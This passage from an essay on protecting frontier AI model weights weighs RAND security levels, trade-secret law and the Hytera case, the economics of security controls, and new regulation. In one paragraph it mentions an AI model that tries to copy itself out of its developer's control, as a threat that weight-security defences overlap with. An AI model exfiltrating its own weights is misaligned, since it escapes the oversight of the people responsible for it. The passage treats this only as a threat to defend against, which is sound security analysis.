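In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed considerably about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that weights could be secure only if the developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, close to the limit of 20 researchers in the earlier example. Others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unjustified.

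RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models, concluding that companies could build them to SL5 today with proven technology. But these centres would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. A developer that serves the public and keeps changing its models would still need another way to secure most of its work.

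In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a fuller plan that also covers training and research. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security engineers from frontier developers worked on the project, and the acknowledgments include security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft does not commit any developer to SL5.

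Developers seem to be some way from that level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. He noted that the companies do not state their levels publicly.

The measures needed against states also interfere most with a developer's work. RAND says that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect the network used for training and research from all outside networks, and they admit that their limits on moving data might make it infeasible to train one model at several distant sites. Lemley hoped trade-secret law would spare companies this sort of inefficiency, but states are the attackers it deters least.

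A developer may not need to defend itself against the most capable states, since RAND says they attempt such operations infrequently. A developer whose model is a year behind the best could reasonably aim for SL3 and rely on the law to deter some employees and rivals. The argument about states applies mainly to the few developers whose models a state would make a priority.

### How far American law reaches

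American trade-secret law does reach some thieves abroad. The leading case concerns Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024) recounts that Hytera struggled to develop competing products and then hired three engineers from Motorola, who downloaded thousands of files before they left. Hytera used the files to launch radios that worked just like Motorola's. Motorola sued in 2017 and won a jury trial.

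The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade-secret owners sue in federal court. In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit held, in a suit brought by Motorola, that the Act can apply to conduct abroad. Maynard Nexsen's *Court Rules Federal Trade Secrets Law Applies to Conduct and Sales* (2024) explains that an owner can sue even if most of the theft happened in another country, so long as someone committed "an act in furtherance" of it in the United States. The owner can recover damages based on the defendant's worldwide sales. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* notes that the court refused Motorola copyright damages for foreign activity because Motorola had not proved an infringement in the United States on which to base them.

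The ruling depends on a section of the older Economic Espionage Act. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* explains that Congress put the right to sue into the same chapter of the U.S. Code, and the section extends "this chapter" to conduct abroad. But the section also refers to furthering an "offense", a word for a crime. Hytera (2025) relied on this wording when it asked the Supreme Court to consider whether private suits reach abroad at all. In Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024), two scholars were also surprised at how easily the court had applied a criminal provision to civil suits.

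If other courts follow the decision, it should help a developer whose weights end up with a foreign company. Someone who copied them from a computer in Virginia would probably have committed an act in the United States, wherever he was. But the developer might not be able to collect on a judgment. Hytera sold radios around the world and had a business to protect, yet two of its subsidiaries that Motorola had also sued later went into bankruptcy. A foreign company with no American customers or property could ignore the judgment unless a court in its own country enforced it.

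Trade-secret law is even harder to enforce against a foreign government. Foreign governments are generally immune from suit in American courts, with some exceptions. Prosecutors can charge a foreign intelligence officer, but they cannot arrest him while he stays in his own country. Damages based on sales would also amount to little if the government ran the model in secret and sold nothing.

Congress had been worried about foreign spies, but prosecutors using the Economic Espionage Act seem to reach mostly insiders and American citizens. These made up most of the 147 defendants in the 95 prosecutions from 1996 to 2008 that Searle (2010) collected in *The Economics of Trade Secrets*. Foreign states may have stolen more than these cases suggest. A prosecution requires someone to notice the theft, identify the thief and, usually, catch him, and a foreign state's spies are likely to be better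 than a disgruntled engineer at avoiding all three.

One of Searle's cases shows how much a thief's choice of buyer matters. Joya Williams and two partners tried to sell Coca-Cola's secrets to Pepsi for $1.5 million. Pepsi, which had a good deal to lose by accepting, reported them to the authorities, and Williams received an eight-year prison sentence. A foreign intelligence service would probably be more receptive to an engineer offering a frontier model's weights.

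Sentences may also be too light to deter theft. Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat, in *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?*, used the same prosecutions to compare the value of the stolen secrets with the thieves' punishments. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, so they calculated the loss that would have justified each sentence. This implied loss averaged about $241,000 in 41 cases, while even the parties' lower estimates of the secrets' value averaged $4.47 million. The two averages cover different sets of cases, but in 16 of the 20 cases with both figures, the implied loss was below the lower estimate.

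Reid and colleagues conclude that trade-secret thieves face "diminished disincentives" and that prosecutors and courts have not used the Act to its full capacity. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A judge may accept the higher value and still give a short sentence for other reasons, which the method accounts for only by making the same adjustments in nearly every case. Congress also raised the maximum fines after the period they studied.

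Owners have their own reasons not to involve the law. Searle describes an earlier study in which the share prices of companies that announced a theft fell by an average of 0.89 per cent after adjusting for market movements. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $445 million. Investors may have been reacting to the loss of the secret rather than the publicity, in which case keeping quiet would only postpone the fall. Even so, a manager who expects an announcement to lower the share price may prefer to keep the theft quiet.

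The law can still make theft harder for a state that needs an accomplice whom the law can reach. Reid and colleagues describe the case of Kexue Huang, who pleaded guilty to economic espionage against Dow AgroSciences and to stealing a trade secret from Cargill, and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison. If such sentences make engineers less willing to help a foreign government, that government may have to use a slower or less certain method. The United States can also punish a foreign company without a trial, as it did when it sanctioned Ding's company.

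### One control against several thieves

Lemley conceded that one fence may protect many secrets. A more serious difficulty for the DuPont argument is that a fence may also protect a single secret from many kinds of thieves.

Suppose the developer with weights worth $1 billion is considering a $40 million data-centre control that makes the weights harder to copy. The control works as well against departing staff and rivals as the restriction in the last example. But it also cuts the chance of theft by a foreign state from 8 to 3 per cent, and the law has no effect on the state.

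| | Theft by staff or rivals | Theft by a state | Expected loss | Cost of control | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection, no control | 10% | 8% | $180 million | none | $180 million |
| No legal protection, control | 2% | 3% | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Legal protection, no control | 2% | 8% | $100 million | none | $100 million |
| Legal protection, control | 1% | 3% | $40 million | $40 million | $80 million |

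(For simplicity, the table ignores the small chance that both kinds of thief succeed.)

With legal protection, the control prevents expected losses of $10 million to staff and rivals and $50 million to the state. The developer therefore buys it whether or not the law applies, so the law doesn't reduce spending on precautions. The law still makes theft by staff and rivals a little rarer, which is worth $10 million to the developer. In the last example, where the developer faced no threat from a state, legal protection was worth $40 million.

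RAND's study gives some reason to think such overlaps are common. According to the study, controls against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. Because each security level includes the ones below it, a developer that wants SL4 protection against states must first adopt the SL3 measures against its own employees.

Thiergart and colleagues mention another possible thief, an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's control. They write that defences against this overlap substantially with defences against states. A court cannot deter a model by threatening it with damages or prison, so this risk also gives the developer a reason to keep the security control.

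The overlap is only partial, however. RAND says that even the measures against the various attackers at SL3 only partly overlap, and that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. In the example, the law would still spare the developer the $40 million if the control reduced the state's chance of success by less than three percentage points. If the control cut that chance only from 8 to 6 per cent, it would save a total of $30 million when the law also applied, so the developer would not buy it.

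The result also changes if the law deters a state's accomplices. Suppose half of the state's successful thefts would need an employee's help, and fear of prison stopped every employee from helping. The state's chance of success would fall to 4 per cent without the control and 1.5 per cent with it. The control would then save $35 million, which is less than it costs. Some employees would surely take the risk, but the example shows that the developer's choice can depend on how the state would get in.

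Precautions for know-how are less likely to overlap with those for weights. A later RAND report on the techniques and design knowledge behind AI notes that a company can keep its weights in one place, while its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Controls at the data centre do little to protect what a researcher remembers. A developer may therefore still want legal protection when researchers leave, even if it has bought the best available security for its weights.

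### After a leak

Even with the DuPont photographs, a competitor would have had to build a methanol plant before it could use the process. A plant takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, so a court would have had a good chance of stopping the competitor. Stolen weights are much easier to use. RAND reported estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when RAND was writing, had cost $78 million to train but less than half a cent to run for each thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and can run the model on rented computers.

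A court could order a known thief to delete his copy and could seize the storage device if it acted in time. It could do very little once somebody had put the weights on the internet, because anyone could then download them. An order against the first thief would not bind most of the people who did, or help the developer identify them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The news reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

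Someone who publishes the weights may not want to profit from them. In the economic models of Friedman and colleagues and of Franzoni and Kaushik, the thief or rival is a business that weighs gains against costs. An employee who leaks the weights out of spite, or because he thinks everyone should have them, makes no profit that a court could take away. Prison may still deter him, but damages probably won't if he could never pay them.

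Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone may download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Motorola sued Hytera in 2017, and the appeals court ruled seven years later. If the developer's $1 billion is profit earned evenly over a four-month lead, an order that stopped a thief after three months would protect only the last $250 million. If the developer failed to notice the theft for nineteen months, as Google did with Ding's, the lead would be gone before it could seek an injunction.

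But a slow remedy can deter theft. A rival that expects to pay damages seven years later has a reason not to steal now, if it expects to be in business then and within the court's reach. If the owner knows whom to sue, courts can also issue temporary orders within days.

A short lead also makes theft less worthwhile, since a thief could wait four months and download a similar model for free. The developer could then relax its expensive precautions as open models caught up. This is less reassuring if the model has some dangerous ability that open models are slower to acquire, or if the developer keeps its best model for its own use and is further ahead than the public comparison suggests.

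### Harm to other people

The losses discussed so far fall only on the developer. RAND gives public security as a second reason to protect frontier models, and the dangers it mentions include misuse in cyberattacks and biotechnology. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious customers, but someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without either safeguard.

Developers' own forecasts suggest the harm from theft could grow. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. They think states would have strong incentives to steal such a model or to stop a rival state from getting it. Both companies benefit when investors believe these forecasts, so the forecasts are not independent evidence.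 But a company that makes them has little excuse for planning its security as though a theft would harm only itself.

The developer in the last section sensibly dropped its $40 million restriction because, with legal protection, it cut the chance of theft by only one percentage point. But suppose a theft would also do $10 billion of harm to other people. The restriction would then save them an expected $100 million, and society would be better off if the developer kept it. Counting the benefits to both the developer and others, the restriction would be worth its cost once the harm to others exceeded $3 billion.

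The law is still useful in this example. Without it, the developer would keep the restriction and the chance of theft would be 2 per cent. Society would pay $40 million for the restriction and bear $220 million in expected harm, including the developer's own loss, for a total of $260 million. With the law and no restriction, the chance of theft is still 2 per cent, but the total falls to $220 million. With both, the total is $150 million. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason to supplement trade-secret law with a duty to protect the weights, not to abolish it.

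A developer would sometimes spend too little on security even if it did not plan to rely on the courts. Suppose a stronger control cost $100 million and cut the chance of theft by a state from 3 to 1 per cent. It would reduce the developer's expected losses by $20 million and other people's by $200 million. A developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

Developers have some selfish reasons to protect other people. A company whose stolen model caused a disaster could lose customers and face lawsuits or new regulation. The company's loss from a theft may also be larger when the model is more dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from the research they do inside the company. If so, weights that could help a hostile state would probably be worth far more than $1 billion to their owner, which would then guard them more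 closely. But there is no reason to expect the owner's loss to grow as fast as everyone else's.

The developer of a harmless model may spend too much on security, because customers may gain part of what the developer loses when the weights are stolen. A duty to secure weights should therefore depend on what a model can do. RAND left out models whose weights are not critical to secure and models whose weights the developers had already published.

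Legislators have begun to impose such duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027.

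A developer cannot drop a precaution that one of these laws requires, however well trade-secret law deters thieves. But the laws leave much to the developer's judgment. Europe requires security to be adequate, and California lets each company write its own framework. California's penalty, capped as enacted at $1 million per violation, would not by itself persuade a company to spend $40 million. A company's framework may matter more in a trade-secret suit, because a developer that had ignored its own published security plan would struggle to convince a judge that it had taken reasonable measures.

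The timing of the duties also matters, because a thief could take a model's weights before the public knows the model exists. The AI policy institute IAPS notes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. The report offers a single standard for reporting the risks of this internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice.

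Some of the necessary precautions may be beyond a private company. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a developer can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, since it cannot investigate them as an intelligence agency would. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach Security Level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If taxpayers would bear much of the harm from a theft, it seems reasonable for them to pay for part of the security.
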